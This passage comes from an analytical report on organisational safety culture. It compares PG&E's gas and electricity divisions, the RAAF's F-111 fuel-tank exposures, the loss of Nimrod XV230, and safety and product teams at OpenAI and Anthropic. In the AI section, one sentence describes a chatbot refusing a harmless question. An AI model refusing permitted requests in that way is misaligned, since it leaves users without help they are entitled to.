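Gas crews held their safety briefings at the job site and recorded them on a form, while electricity crews held theirs at the service centre at the start of the shift, where supervisors chose from prepared material. On-site briefings probably work better, because people can see the hazards they are discussing. But NorthStar found the quality of briefings inconsistent across the company. At some sites, crews invited the consultants to sign a safety analysis discussed hours before the consultants arrived, which suggests that people were completing the form without thinking about its purpose.

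The divisions also chose different safety work to show the consultants. The electricity division concentrated on injuries to workers, emergency response and employees' skills. The gas division presented pipeline work, a system for correcting faults and certificates from outside bodies. Power generation emphasised analysing incidents, coaching and preventing machines from being restarted during maintenance. All three divisions shared only two of the many projects.

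These choices suggest that the gas business had paid more attention to process safety and the electricity business more to personal safety. Preventing wildfires is a matter of process safety, so, as at BP, fewer crew injuries would not have made a disaster less likely.

The gas division was not ahead in everything. NorthStar recommended that gas and power generation copy the electricity division's "Reach Every Employee" programme. It also found that the gas division's incident investigation procedures gave no timetable for the most thorough type of investigation. For power generation, it also recommended refresher training like that of the other two divisions.

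Differences in staffing might explain why power generation did well, but not why gas did better than electricity. The table gives rough ratios calculated from NorthStar's figures. It excludes head-office safety specialists, and the supervisor figure for power generation includes the nuclear plant.

| | Gas | Electricity | Power generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees per supervisor | 14 | 15 | 9 |
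| Field employees per safety specialist | 1,100 | 600 | 130 |

Gas had almost as many employees per supervisor as electricity and far fewer safety specialists for its size. Most field crews hardly knew who their specialist was, so adding more specialists might have made little difference.

### How PG&E ranked the risk of wildfire

After San Bruno, PG&E introduced a planning process modelled on one at General Electric. Experts in each division scored that division's risks by how often something might go wrong and how bad a plausible worst case would be. Safety had a weight of 30 per cent in the score, the same as financial loss, and reliability of supply had 25 per cent. Senior officers then discussed the highest-scoring risks before they set budgets.

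In 2014 the five highest risks in the company all belonged to the gas division, starting with corrosion. Wildfire came 13th. It rose to sixth in 2015 but fell to 11th in 2016, below the risk of changes to greenhouse gas regulations. It fell because other risks had overtaken it, while its own score barely changed, from 626 to 623, so the fall does not mean that the electricity division had become less worried about fire.

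The ranking shows where senior managers' attention was. Four years after San Bruno, they were discussing gas explosions far more than fires, as one would expect if a recent accident had shaped the company's idea of danger. One large fire does not prove that the score was wrong, and when a company lists two dozen serious risks, a later disaster will usually be on the list but not at the top.

It is impossible to tell whether gas also received more money for safety, because PG&E labelled nearly all its spending on maintenance and equipment as safety-related, including work that mainly kept the supply reliable. The board did approve spending on a large pipeline programme before it knew whether the regulator would let the company recover the money from customers. The programme was supposed to replace 185 miles of pipe and pressure-test another 783 by 2014.

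Cost pressure is a weak explanation for the difference between the divisions, at least in 2016. That October, the presidents of the gas and electricity businesses jointly announced company-wide savings of $300 million, partly by leaving some jobs unfilled. It is unclear how much each division had to contribute.

### What the other divisions borrowed from nuclear

Employees at the nuclear plant used a corrective action programme, in which anyone can report a problem and managers must track it until someone has dealt with it. PG&E adapted the programme for gas in 2013 but did not introduce it in the electricity division until late 2016. Gas therefore had a three-year start with a method the company could have used in either division.

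Only 28 per cent of gas employees used the programme in its first 32 months. Some users told NorthStar that they never heard what had happened to their report, and a few said they would probably not use it again. Employees' habits may have changed much less than the list of new programmes suggests.

The company's leaders also borrowed from nuclear power. In December 2011 the board created a committee for nuclear matters, operations and safety. It had first looked at other companies and found that 15 of 18 with nuclear plants had a board committee on nuclear matters. Only three of the 30 companies with which PG&E usually compared itself had a board committee with "safety" in its name. The presidents of the gas and electricity businesses had also taken a course for executives who are responsible for a nuclear plant but lack nuclear training.

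These examples partly support the structural explanation. People elsewhere in PG&E saw Diablo Canyon as separate, and NorthStar attributed the plant's distinct culture to how heavily it was regulated and overseen. Nuclear plants receive so much oversight because reactors are dangerous, so the hazard produced the culture through regulation. But the same practices could work in divisions with other hazards. The gas division adopted them after San Bruno, although its pipes had been just as dangerous before.

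### Why gas changed before electricity

NorthStar thought PG&E had reformed itself in reaction to urgent problems and without a plan for the whole company. The most urgent problem was gas. In June 2011 PG&E put gas under its own executive, Nick Stavropoulos, whom it hired from the energy company National Grid. Two senior managers had previously split the work. California required its gas companies to test or replace any transmission pipe without reliable records, and an October 2011 law required them to file safety plans. When a federal court ordered an independent monitor for PG&E in January 2017, the monitor's duties still included the safety of gas transmission pipes. NorthStar describes no comparable pressure on the electricity division in those years.

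NorthStar also blamed the way the company was organised. Each division wrote its own safety plan, and the plans were not coordinated. From August 2015 to March 2017, gas and electricity had separate presidents. The corporate safety office, which might have spread good practice, was weak. Its most senior post dealing only with safety and health was vacant for nearly two years in total between 2012 and 2016, and the company's chief safety officer had never run a safety department or worked in utility operations before joining PG&E.

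These weaknesses explain why the difference lasted better than they explain why it arose. An ineffective safety office could not help any of the divisions much, so its turnover does not explain why gas did better than electricity. The two presidents took office after gas had begun its main reforms. Separate management allowed the divisions to develop differently, as autonomy did for BP's refineries, but something else must have led the gas division to reform.

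The push for change could have come from the accident or from the new leadership. The two are hard to separate because PG&E hired Stavropoulos as part of rebuilding its gas business after the San Bruno explosion. An experienced manager might have improved the division without the accident, but PG&E did not appoint one until after it had killed eight people. The accident probably mattered most because it made possible changes that managers had previously put off.

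Power generation is a problem for this explanation, because it also did better than electricity but had only smaller accidents, not a disaster like San Bruno. A contractor died while dismantling a tank at the old Kern power plant in 2012, and the plant's demolition seriously injured a member of the public the following year. Nuclear habits may have spread to the division through management, since by 2016 it reported to PG&E's chief nuclear officer, although until 2015 it had belonged to the same organisation as electricity transmission and distribution. It was also much smaller and had more supervisors for its size. NorthStar does not say which of these factors mattered.

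The structural explanation does not account for the ranking as a whole either. NorthStar's view that different risks justify somewhat different cultures is reasonable, since a dam operator and a line worker need different habits. But we cannot infer from it which division should be more careful. If greater danger makes people more careful, electricity should probably have matched gas, because a wildfire can kill far more people than a burst pipe.

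### The electricity division after its own disaster

On 8 November 2018, a worn hook broke on a transmission line about a century old in the hills of northern California. The line came loose and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E concluded that its equipment was probably the cause and took a $10.5 billion charge for claims from the fire, according to Utility Dive. Its power lines were already suspected of starting wildfires in 2017, and YubaNet (2019) reported that the CPUC had opened a case to decide whether to fine the company over its part in them.

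In both San Bruno and the Camp Fire, a component that had been in place for decades failed after a long period in which nothing had forced people to look at it closely. This suggests that, eight years after San Bruno, the gas division's lesson about old equipment had not reached the electricity division. NorthStar had warned in 2017 that lessons learned in one division were not reaching the others.

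Before the fire, PG&E tried to produce a plan for the whole company. Its *Safety Culture and Governance OII Prepared Testimony*, submitted in January 2018, contains a "One PG&E Occupational Health and Safety Plan". Occupational safety means protecting people at work, so even a very good plan might have done little to prevent the fire in Paradise.

Three weeks after the fire, the CPUC ordered the company to carry out NorthStar's recommendations, which numbered 60, according to KTVU's *CPUC orders PG&E to implement 60 safety improvement recommendations*. The order came out of the investigation that followed San Bruno. A draft decision, with NorthStar's review attached, dates from 25 October, two weeks before the fire. According to YubaNet's *PUC Orders PG&E to Implement Recommendations to Improve Its Safety Culture*, the CPUC's president, Michael Picker, saw "a few bright spots" but thought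 PG&E still ran many safety programmes without considering how they fitted together.

In December 2018 the CPUC asked whether it should break up PG&E. The CPUC's *PG&E Safety Culture Investigation* lists options including separate gas and electricity companies, smaller regional companies and public ownership. Separating gas from electricity would have gone against NorthStar's advice to coordinate the divisions more closely. A company that ran only power lines could not have neglected them in favour of gas, but it would have found it harder to learn from the gas and nuclear divisions. The evidence from PG&E does not show which matters more, because the divisions had shared an owner for decades and still learned from each other slowly.

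NorthStar reported again in March 2019 and found "significant improvements" in the company's safety culture and processes, according to Utility Dive. However, some changes were slow, and PG&E was still introducing new safety programmes without analysing their costs and benefits in detail. Less than five months had passed since the Camp Fire, so much of the improvement may have come from work that began after the 2017 review. The report is therefore weak evidence about how the fire affected the electricity division.

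Outside pressure on electricity became much more like the earlier pressure on gas. Gas companies had to file safety plans after San Bruno, and a 2019 California law went further for electricity companies by introducing annual state assessments of their safety culture. PG&E's *Advice 5786-E* (2020) describes quarterly filings in which the company must report on its wildfire plan and on the recommendations of its latest culture assessment and its board's safety committee. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Pacific Gas and Electric 2021 Safety Culture Assessment* used a workforce survey and managers' assessment of their own company.

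People in the electricity business also began to behave differently. In October 2018, shortly before the Camp Fire, PG&E cut off power to prevent fires for the first time. A year later it did so on a much larger scale, leaving hundreds of thousands of customers without electricity during dry, windy weather. An electricity company's main job is to keep the power on, so this is fairly strong evidence that managers had become more willing to give up output for safety. It is weaker evidence about the crews who inspect and repair the lines. The Dixie Fire, one of the largest in the state's history, began in 2021 when a tree fell against a PG&E line.

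Continuing accidents do not prove that a division has failed to change, and the gas division also had accidents after San Bruno. Reviewing ten years of gas reform, the California State Senate (2020) cited a 2017 pipeline explosion at another company, SoCalGas, as evidence that reform had not removed the danger. It argued that safety means maintaining the conditions that prevent accidents. By that standard, researchers would need to know how often crews found and repaired worn equipment before and after 2018.

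The CPUC closed its investigation in May 2023, almost eight years after opening it. The CPUC's *Advice Letter No. 4777-G/6993-E* (2023) refers to a plan for tracking 13 of NorthStar's recommendations after the closure. In its *Modified SPD Staff Report*, the CPUC drew these from the 2017 review and the 2019 update. In 2025 the CPUC adopted a broader framework for assessing safety culture at energy companies.

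None of this repeats NorthStar's 2017 comparison of the divisions. The electricity division probably changed after its own disaster, as the gas division had, since the new laws and the power cuts are hard to explain otherwise. It is unknown whether it caught up with gas. To find out, someone would have to ask both divisions the same questions, get enough respondents in each for reliable averages, and publish the results separately.

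### When the hazard itself grows

Drought and hotter weather have made California's forests burn more easily, and more people have built homes in or near them. As a result, the electricity division's work became more dangerous even where its lines and crews stayed the same. Over the same years, the hazard from gas pipes probably fell as PG&E tested and replaced them.

The earlier model of precaution shows why this matters. Take a unit with a small hazard and weak pressure, where an accident would cause a loss of 100. Its ideal precaution is 2.3 and its expected loss is 1. If drought raises the possible loss to 1,000, the ideal precaution rises to 4.6. A unit that keeps its old habits stays at 2.3, and its expected loss becomes:

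0.1 × e^(−2.3) × 1,000 ≈ 10

The expected loss here is the same as in the unit that had cut its precautions under strong pressure, but nobody has cut a budget or lowered a standard. An investigator might never find a moment when the culture got worse, because the crews were as careful as they had been twenty years earlier, while the forest around them had changed.

The electricity division may have fallen behind gas partly because it did not change as the wildfire danger grew. If so, hazard explains more of the difference than the comparison of 2010 with 2017 suggests, but not in the way the structural explanation usually claims. If people adjusted to danger automatically, the division would have become more careful with each dry year. PG&E moved wildfire up its list of risks in 2015, so some people had noticed the danger, but they had not done enough by 2018.

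Comparing PG&E with other utilities helps show whether companies become more careful because the hazard grows or because they have had a disaster. If the growing hazard is the cause, companies with lines through dry country should all change at about the same time, whereas if disasters are the cause, each should change mainly after its own. San Diego Gas & Electric fits the second explanation. Its lines were involved in destructive fires in 2007, and it was cutting off power in dangerous weather years before PG&E was. Southern California is often drier and windier, so the hazard there may also have grown sooner. But PG&E could have followed San Diego Gas & Electric's example earlier, and it adopted the practice widely only after fires of its own.

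## Two air forces: flight safety, ground safety and the effect of cost targets

An air force's most obvious danger is a crash, but its maintenance workers can also suffer harm that takes years to appear. The Australian air force took great care to prevent crashes but neglected the health of the people who repaired its aircraft. British officials became less attentive to flight safety even though flying was as dangerous as ever. Visible hazards therefore tend to get more care, but an organisation can become less careful about even a visible and deadly hazard when its priorities change.

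### The F-111 fuel tanks

The Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) bought the F-111, an American strike aircraft, before anyone had fully tested its technology. The sealant in its fuel tanks was defective, and the tanks leaked. From the late 1970s, workers at the Amberley base in Queensland climbed inside the tanks to strip out the old sealant and apply new sealant. The rearmost tank was so small that if a worker in full protective gear passed out there, a colleague could not pull him out.

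The first repair programme used SR51, a toxic chemical that made workers smell so bad that they could not go to the mess or the cinema. In the last programme, from 1996 to early 2000, workers sprayed sealant inside the tanks. In the Royal Australian Air Force's *Chemical Exposure of Air Force Maintenance Workers* (2001), a Board of Inquiry estimated that more than 400 people had suffered long-term health problems, such as memory loss, headaches and mood disorders.

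To reach this figure, the Board first identified 662 people whose work might have exposed them to the chemicals. A medical consultant analysed health questionnaires from 110 of them, and 66 per cent reported current symptoms that they blamed on the work. Applying that percentage to all 662 gives about 437 people. However, the calculation relies on the workers' own opinions about the cause and does not compare the workers with similar people who had never worked in the tanks.

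In February 2000 an occupational physician compared fuel-tank workers with other maintenance workers. He found significantly more symptoms of solvent exposure among the fuel-tank workers, but their section then had only 30 people. The Board decided that it needed to show only that the work had more probably than not caused the harm. One of its reasons was that its recommendations would lose much of their urgency if the work had harmed nobody. That is a reason to want the conclusion, but it doesn't support it. The work very probably harmed people, but the figure of 400 is much less certain.

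### How the air force managed the two kinds of safety

The Board thought that many other organisations could learn from how the RAAF managed flight safety. The table compares this with how the RAAF managed the safety of ground workers.

| | Flight safety | Safety of ground workers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Pilots reported near misses, including their own unseen errors, without blame | The incident form was designed for injuries, and most hazard reports concerned things like potholes and missing signs |
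| Investigation | A trained team looked for the organisational causes of every aircraft accident | No equivalent team |
| New procedures | Qualified engineers designed, reviewed and approved each change | Workers tried out gloves for themselves while doing the job |
| Audits | Central auditors set deadlines, and a workshop had to comply to keep its authorisation | One sergeant did the audits, and he did none in 1999 |
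| Doctors | Aviation medicine was a recognised specialism | General occupational medicine was not |
| Head of the safety agency in 2001 | A group captain who had commanded a flying wing | An acting wing commander, one rank lower, with a background in environmental health |

Aircrew and ground workers sometimes had almost the same problem. A fighter pilot once saw stars for five seconds and later felt sick. Technicians examined the aircraft and replaced part of its oxygen system as a precaution, and investigators eventually blamed a stomach virus. Several ground workers felt dizzy or nearly passed out inside fuel tanks, where losing consciousness could have killed them, but nobody filed a report.

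Helicopter crews who wore double hearing protection could not hear the radio. They filed 23 reports, commanders cancelled several flights, and the air force eventually provided a new helmet and earpiece. When respirators stopped fuel-tank workers from seeing what they were doing, the workers took them off and carried on.

The fuel-tank workers were under pressure to return aircraft to service. During the spray programme, they had the hangar for five days per aircraft before others needed it. One worker spent eight hours in his protective suit without a drink. In the earlier programmes, gloves fell apart within five minutes of touching the chemicals, and people worked with bare hands because fetching new pairs kept interrupting the job. Yet one commander told the Board that safety came first throughout the management chain. As at BP's refineries, senior people had a much more favourable view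 of safety than those doing the work.

### Why a year of medical warnings achieved so little

In late 1998, fuel-tank workers began comparing symptoms. According to one story, a man who could not get his soap to lather in the shower realised that he had not turned the water on. Two workers visited the base's medical centre without result. In February 1999 the officer in charge of aircraft maintenance wrote to the centre describing the symptoms and proposing tests. Staff tested the workers' blood, liver function and urine, found nothing wrong and wrote in March that the protective measures were adequate.

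Most of these tests were too general to diagnose chemical poisoning. A more specific urine test for exposure to toluene, one of the solvents, was also negative, and the Board accepted that staff could reasonably find this reassuring. They did not discover until around the end of the year that toluene could pass through the protective suits. The air force suspended spraying at the end of January 2000.

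The warnings failed partly because this kind of harm is hard to diagnose. Headaches and poor memory have many causes, and the Board thought that doctors generally trust test results more than patients' accounts. The medical centre was also poorly placed to find the cause because it gave priority to aircrew. A 1990 policy ranked eight duties for environmental health staff by importance, with workplace assessments sixth and occupational health assessments seventh.

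Cost-cutting made matters worse. A former head of the air force's health services said that the force's own specialism in occupational medicine had virtually disappeared by the end of 1993, after cuts and reorganisation. By 2001 most of Amberley's doctors were contractors paid to see patients in the surgery. One of them had treated fuel-tank workers without ever visiting their hangar. The chemicals had not become harder to detect in those years, so the nature of the hazard cannot explain this decline in medical expertise.

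### Whether visibility explains the difference

How soon harm appears and how easily people can trace it to its cause are structural factors. Solvents can take months or years to damage someone's health, whoever manages the hangar. A crash happens at a known time and place and is obvious to everyone. Investigators then look for the cause, while newspapers and politicians demand action.

Fourteen military aircraft crashed in Australia in the two years to July 1992, killing 23 people, and a television documentary added to public concern. The air force's Director of Flying Safety told the Board that the accidents had caused a cultural shift. The Board believed that air safety had a very high priority partly because crashes are so visible, while failures on the ground attracted less attention and money.

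Chemical exposure at Amberley also went unreported because it was routine. One supervisor insisted that his section had no accidents, although he remembered fumes overcoming a man there. As with process safety at BP, the injury figures did not reflect the danger. The Board cites an estimate that diseases caused by hazardous substances at work kill four times as many Australians as workplace injuries do, so an organisation that worries mainly about visible harm may be ignoring the cause of most of these deaths.

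The visibility of the harm cannot fully explain the cultural shift, though, because crashes were just as visible before it. The hazard determined which kind of accident could cause public alarm, but the Australian air force changed only after accidents had happened, as PG&E's gas division did after San Bruno.

### Whether the air force valued aircraft more than people

The Board's other explanation was that the RAAF put "platforms before people", platforms being a military term for aircraft, ships and other vehicles that carry weapons. In 1979 and 1980 one man burned used SR51 in an incinerator in a remote corner of the base. He was often covered in the chemical, and nobody acted on his complaints of memory loss and vertigo. But the air force forbade him to run the incinerator while an F-111 was taking off, in case the fumes damaged the aircraft.

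The air force also asked a defence laboratory's expert on sealants whether SR51 was poisonous, although he stressed that he was not a toxicologist. The Board thought it inconceivable that the air force would have asked a toxicologist for advice on sealants.

Comparing different kinds of hazard helps to separate the two explanations. If visibility mattered most, the air force should have dealt well with obvious dangers and badly with hidden ones. If its priorities mattered most, it should have dealt well with threats to aircraft and badly with threats to maintenance workers. The table sorts some of the Board's findings by how visible the hazard was and whether it threatened aircraft or maintenance workers.

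| | Threat to aircraft or aircrew | Threat to maintenance workers |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden or obvious | Crashes: a trained team investigated every one | Workers unconscious in the tanks: medical staff did not question the working methods |
| Slow or hard to see | Scratches on the airframe's steel: special training and close supervision | Chemical exposure: no effective action for two decades |

The F-111's frame contained a very strong steel that could fail in flight if scratched, and several American F-111s had crashed for this reason. A scratch is easy to miss and may do no harm for a long time, but the RAAF trained its maintenance staff to protect the steel, explained why this mattered and corrected lapses quickly. The RAAF could therefore make people careful about a hidden danger when that danger threatened an aircraft.

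On this evidence, the air force's priorities explain more than visibility does. But a damaged frame could lead to a crash, which people could easily imagine even if they could not see the scratch. Separating the two explanations fully would require a case of a slow threat to aircraft that never had dramatic results.

Neither explanation accounts for the risk of an explosion in the fuel tanks. Instructions for the spray programme required two hoses to supply air to each tank and two to extract it. Workers disconnected the extraction hoses because they were too noisy, and did not use the supply hoses because they blocked the entrance and stirred the spray into a fog. Workers were also supposed to stop if the vapour rose above 10 per cent of the concentration at which it could explode, but the spray clogged the monitors. In an American test, the vapour reached 78 per cent of that concentration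 within ten minutes and was still rising. The Board had no such measurements from Amberley, but inferred that the air in the tanks there must often have been explosive.

An explosion would have been as sudden as a crash, and would probably have killed the worker inside the tank and wrecked a valuable aircraft. Even an organisation that cared only about visible accidents, or only about its aircraft, had reason to guard against one. Senior commanders did not know that workers had stopped using the ventilation, and new supervisors probably assumed the existing practice was approved. No tank had exploded, so workers had no reason from experience to stop working without ventilation, much as earlier safe flights had reassured Challenger's engineers.

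The priority the RAAF gave to flying is also hard to classify. An air force exists to fly, so it will probably always put operations ahead of maintenance in some respects. But the RAAF could have flown the same aircraft while giving its mechanics proper medical care, so the low priority it gave their health was not structural. The Board described the priority given to operations as deep-seated in the RAAF's culture, which suggests it was inherited.

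Military discipline helped the problem persist. During the early work, one man who refused to go back into the tanks received seven days' detention. Maintenance workers had no union, and the Chief of the Defence Force had exempted the military from legal provisions for elected safety representatives. A civilian worker with the same complaint could have taken it to someone outside the chain of command.

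The Board combined both explanations in a diagram of causes. It traced the greater concern for air safety to public alarm about crashes, and the reliance on masks and gloves partly to the habit of putting aircraft first. It attributed many organisational failings, such as the lack of a powerful ground safety agency, to the air force's values.

Hopkins, who was a member of the Board, returned to the case in his book *Safety, Culture and Risk* (2005). He compared it with a fatal train crash at Glenbrook, near Sydney, and examined how both organisations had become blind to risks. He later argued that the organisation chart creates culture, which reverses a link in the Board's diagram that ran from values to organisation. The Board's recommendations already partly reflected this view. The Board wanted the head of ground safety to have the same rank as the head of flying safety, and to be an engineer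 who had commanded a maintenance organisation.

The two accounts are compatible. Low regard for ground safety can lead an air force to put a junior officer in charge of it, whose low rank then makes the subject easier for commanders to ignore. But if Hopkins is right, promoting that officer should improve the care of maintenance workers, even though chemical harm would still be slow to appear and hard to notice.

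### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Production pressure also affected flight safety in Australia. In 1999 the Directorate of Flying Safety examined one maintenance squadron and found that people were violating approved procedures and standards were falling. The wing's commander took the findings to mean that only luck had prevented an accident. In Britain, a similar conflict between resources and workload preceded the loss of an aircraft.

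On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, explains in his 2013 talk *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe and that enemy fire played no part.

The RAF had a chance to find the danger when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared a safety case, a document that identifies an aircraft's hazards and shows how to control them. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, a page on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, quotes a passage from the review that calls the safety case "riddled with errors" and says that it missed the key dangers.

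Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) argues, in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, that financial targets and constant reorganisation had drawn attention away from airworthiness, meaning whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The changes began with a government defence review in 1998. The ministry's budget fell by 3 per cent between 2000 and 2003, and planners assumed that the ministry would also become 3 per cent more efficient every year until 2004. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported aircraft in service, had to cut the cost of its output by 20 per cent in five years. A manager could see this as a modest saving each year, since it averages about 4.4 per cent annually.

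The ministry reorganised repeatedly to find these savings. It moved from organising staff by function, such as engineering, towards teams that each managed a type of equipment. In the process it abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and lost its Inspectorate of Flight Safety. It also removed a senior level of supervision above the leader of the Nimrod team, who told Haddon-Cave that he had felt abandoned.

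The team leader had to save money, carry out the reorganisation and support aircraft in two wars. He also had to keep the old Nimrods flying longer than planned because their replacements were late. Haddon-Cave concluded that these demands distracted him from the safety case and partly explained his failures, but did not excuse them. A former senior RAF officer said that a successful career depended on managing airworthiness well in the late 1990s, but on being "on top of your budget" by 2004.

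### Why the danger of flying did not protect the Nimrod

The Nimrods did not become safer while the ministry was saving money. They were nearly 30 years old in 1998, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then increased the demands on them. If danger alone kept people careful, attention to airworthiness should have increased. Haddon-Cave's account fits the earlier model of precaution much better, because the savings targets gave managers more reason to limit precautions.

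The people closest to the aircraft remained worried. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave heard many of the same complaints when he visited the Nimrods' base ten years later. Attention to safety therefore probably declined most among the people managing budgets and support contracts, who were responsible for the hazard but did not have to fly in the aircraft.

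A crash is easy to see, but its causes may be as slow and hard to detect as solvent poisoning. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's managers had not monitored trends in fuel leaks or studied past failures in its hot-air ducts. A leak that does not catch fire looks like a routine repair, whereas a savings target has a figure and a deadline, so managers soon know whether they have missed it. The visibility of harm also helps to explain the British case, because people feared a crash but could not see how close they were to one.

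The timing of the decline is less certain than Haddon-Cave's account suggests. His own evidence shows that the Nimrod force was already short of experienced people in July 1998, before most of the changes he criticises. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a website critical of the review, claims that the ministry cut the direct airworthiness budget by 28 per cent three times in a row from 1991, and that the later 20 per cent saving had little or no effect on airworthiness. Both claims need independent confirmation. If they are right, the decline started earlier, but changing budgets would still explain it better than the unchanging danger of flight.

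The danger from the hot pipe existed long before 1998, and Haddon-Cave counted seven steps towards the loss, spread over 30 years. The RAF had not removed the danger when it still had a chief engineer and full audits, so the abolished posts do not prove that better-funded managers would have saved the aircraft. They are much better evidence that the ministry had reduced its attention to airworthiness than that this reduction caused the fire.

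### How hindsight affects both inquiries

Both inquiries began after people had suffered harm, and knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people descriptions of unfamiliar events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told judged that ending to be more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. An investigator who reads an old memo about fuel leaks has the same problem, because its writer had many other worries and did not know which would matter.

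Both inquiries also share the weakness of Rasmussen's evidence, which came largely from accidents. Suppose that 80 out of 100 aircraft fleets have had budget cuts and written warnings, but the cuts do not affect safety and every fleet has a 5 per cent chance of an accident. We would expect four accidents among the 80 fleets and one among the other 20, so inquiries would find cuts and warnings in four cases out of five. If the cuts instead doubled the risk to 10 per cent, we would expect eight accidents among the 80 and still one among the other 20, so inquiries would find both in eight cases out of nine. It would be very hard to tell these situations apart by studying only the fleets that had accidents.

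The Australian inquiry has a related weakness, because it was likely to attribute the harm to the organisation whatever else had contributed. Hopkins joined in December 2000, after the other two members had concluded that the causes were systemic and looked for an expert in such causes. The Board also made clear that it did not want to identify individual failings. However, the hundreds of statements it collected gave a fairly consistent picture.

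Hindsight is much less likely to have distorted some of the evidence. The RAAF's reporting forms and its ranking of medical duties would show unequal care even if nobody had fallen ill. In Britain, the savings targets and the abolition of the chief engineer's post are documented, but the officer's remark about budgets dates from 2008, two years after the crash, so hindsight may have influenced it.

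Warnings from before the harm became known are also valuable. In 1981 an RAAF working party that had studied spray painters recommended applying its findings on toxic chemicals to the F-111 tank repairs as well, but the air force did not act on this effectively. The 1998 report on the Nimrod also came early, but it warned about staffing and resources in general, not about fuel reaching a particular hot pipe. Judging how much officials should have learned from it would require knowing how many similar warnings about other aircraft were not followed by an accident.

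## Research, safety and product teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

People at OpenAI have disagreed about risk since at least 2019, and many of those who wanted more caution have left, some for Anthropic. The disagreement never followed team lines very closely, even though safety researchers look for dangers and product staff have services to sell. Some people held strong views about AI before either company hired them, and competition later led both companies to weaken their promises.

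### What the teams do and when they see harm

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to do tasks such as answering questions or writing software. Research teams train models, product teams turn them into services such as ChatGPT, and deployment teams release and monitor them or help customers install them. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities and work on alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend.

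The entries in the table are mostly inferences from the work, not measurements.

| Team | What probably earns promotion | How soon members see harm from their mistakes | Where many members come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | More capable models | Soon if training fails, but perhaps never if a flaw appears only in use | Universities |
| Safety | Finding a danger or a way to control it | Often never, because the worst harms they study have not happened | Universities and the AI safety movement |
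| Product | New features, more users and more revenue | Within days for a fault, much later for gradual harm to users | Start-ups and other technology companies |
| Deployment | Reliable service, new customers and less misuse | Within hours or days for obvious misuse | Security, software operations and sales |

If departments adapt to their surroundings, as Lawrence and Lorsch found in the plastics industry, product teams would probably fix the faults that users notice faster than the rest. They also see the drawbacks of precaution sooner than its benefits. A user may complain the same day a chatbot refuses a harmless question, but someone who follows its slightly bad medical advice may never connect the advice with the result.

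A research team can also test a model thoroughly and still miss a danger. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because harm depends on how the components, the users and the organisation interact. Their example is a program that helped to decide which American patients needed extra care. It used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias.

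Kroll and colleagues also think that incentives tend to shift effort from safety work, which adds cost and delay, to making a system do more. Their evidence comes largely from older disasters such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, so it gives a reason to expect this shift in AI companies but does not show how common it is there.

*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) gives some direct evidence from interviews, held before ChatGPT, with eight people whose work touched on the possible harms of AI systems. It found that the teams using formal methods to look for hazards were mainly in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere people often skipped the work because it took time, and some organisations discouraged it because knowing about a hazard might make them liable. One interviewee had invented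 a method that a company liked but found too slow for its schedule.

Professional status mattered too. A designer on one team usually missed discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", and some engineers withheld details from safety staff they did not consider technical enough. Eight interviews cannot show how common this was, particularly since Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people and suspected that the subject put some of them off. Their descriptions of the interviewees do not mention OpenAI or Anthropic.

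Safety work and product work are hard to separate in practice. Hao (2025), in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, points out that several of the techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This makes a model more obedient and also much easier to sell. Many safety researchers felt the company was using their work for the opposite of what they had intended.

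### Beliefs that people brought with them

Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI for years, reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was already calling its internal factions tribes in 2019. Many members of one faction, which Hao calls the Safety clan, were early followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Effective altruists count rogue AI among the few threats that could destroy humanity, and they argue that even a small chance of losing the whole future deserves a great deal of effort to prevent.

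Online forums on AI safety encouraged their readers to take jobs at the leading AI companies, especially those that seemed to need watchdogs. Safety work therefore attracted people who were already worried, so their attitude cannot come entirely from the job. In the earlier model, precaution depends on the logarithm of the accident's probability, so a person who thinks an accident is ten times as likely as her colleague does will choose ln 10, or about 2.3, more units of precaution, even if they have the same job, budget and hazard.

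Beliefs about AI risk did not always follow job titles, and OpenAI's head of research sided with safety staff against other executives. Dario Amodei was vice president of research and his sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy, according to Fortune (2025). Both left in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Hao writes that the founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. They also objected to his conduct, including his lack of openness about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

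Hao criticises both sides. She thinks they agreed that very powerful AI was coming and that they should be the ones to control it. Her book lacks OpenAI's own version of events. She told Big Think that the company had not responded to the book, although Altman had hinted before publication that people should read two other books instead.

### ChatGPT and the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became a household name. Hundreds of people then joined, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees had come from AI research or the safety community. Fortune (2024) suggests that some of the company's later troubles came from a clash between these groups' cultures. Hiring can change a company's average attitude to risk even if no individual's attitude changes.

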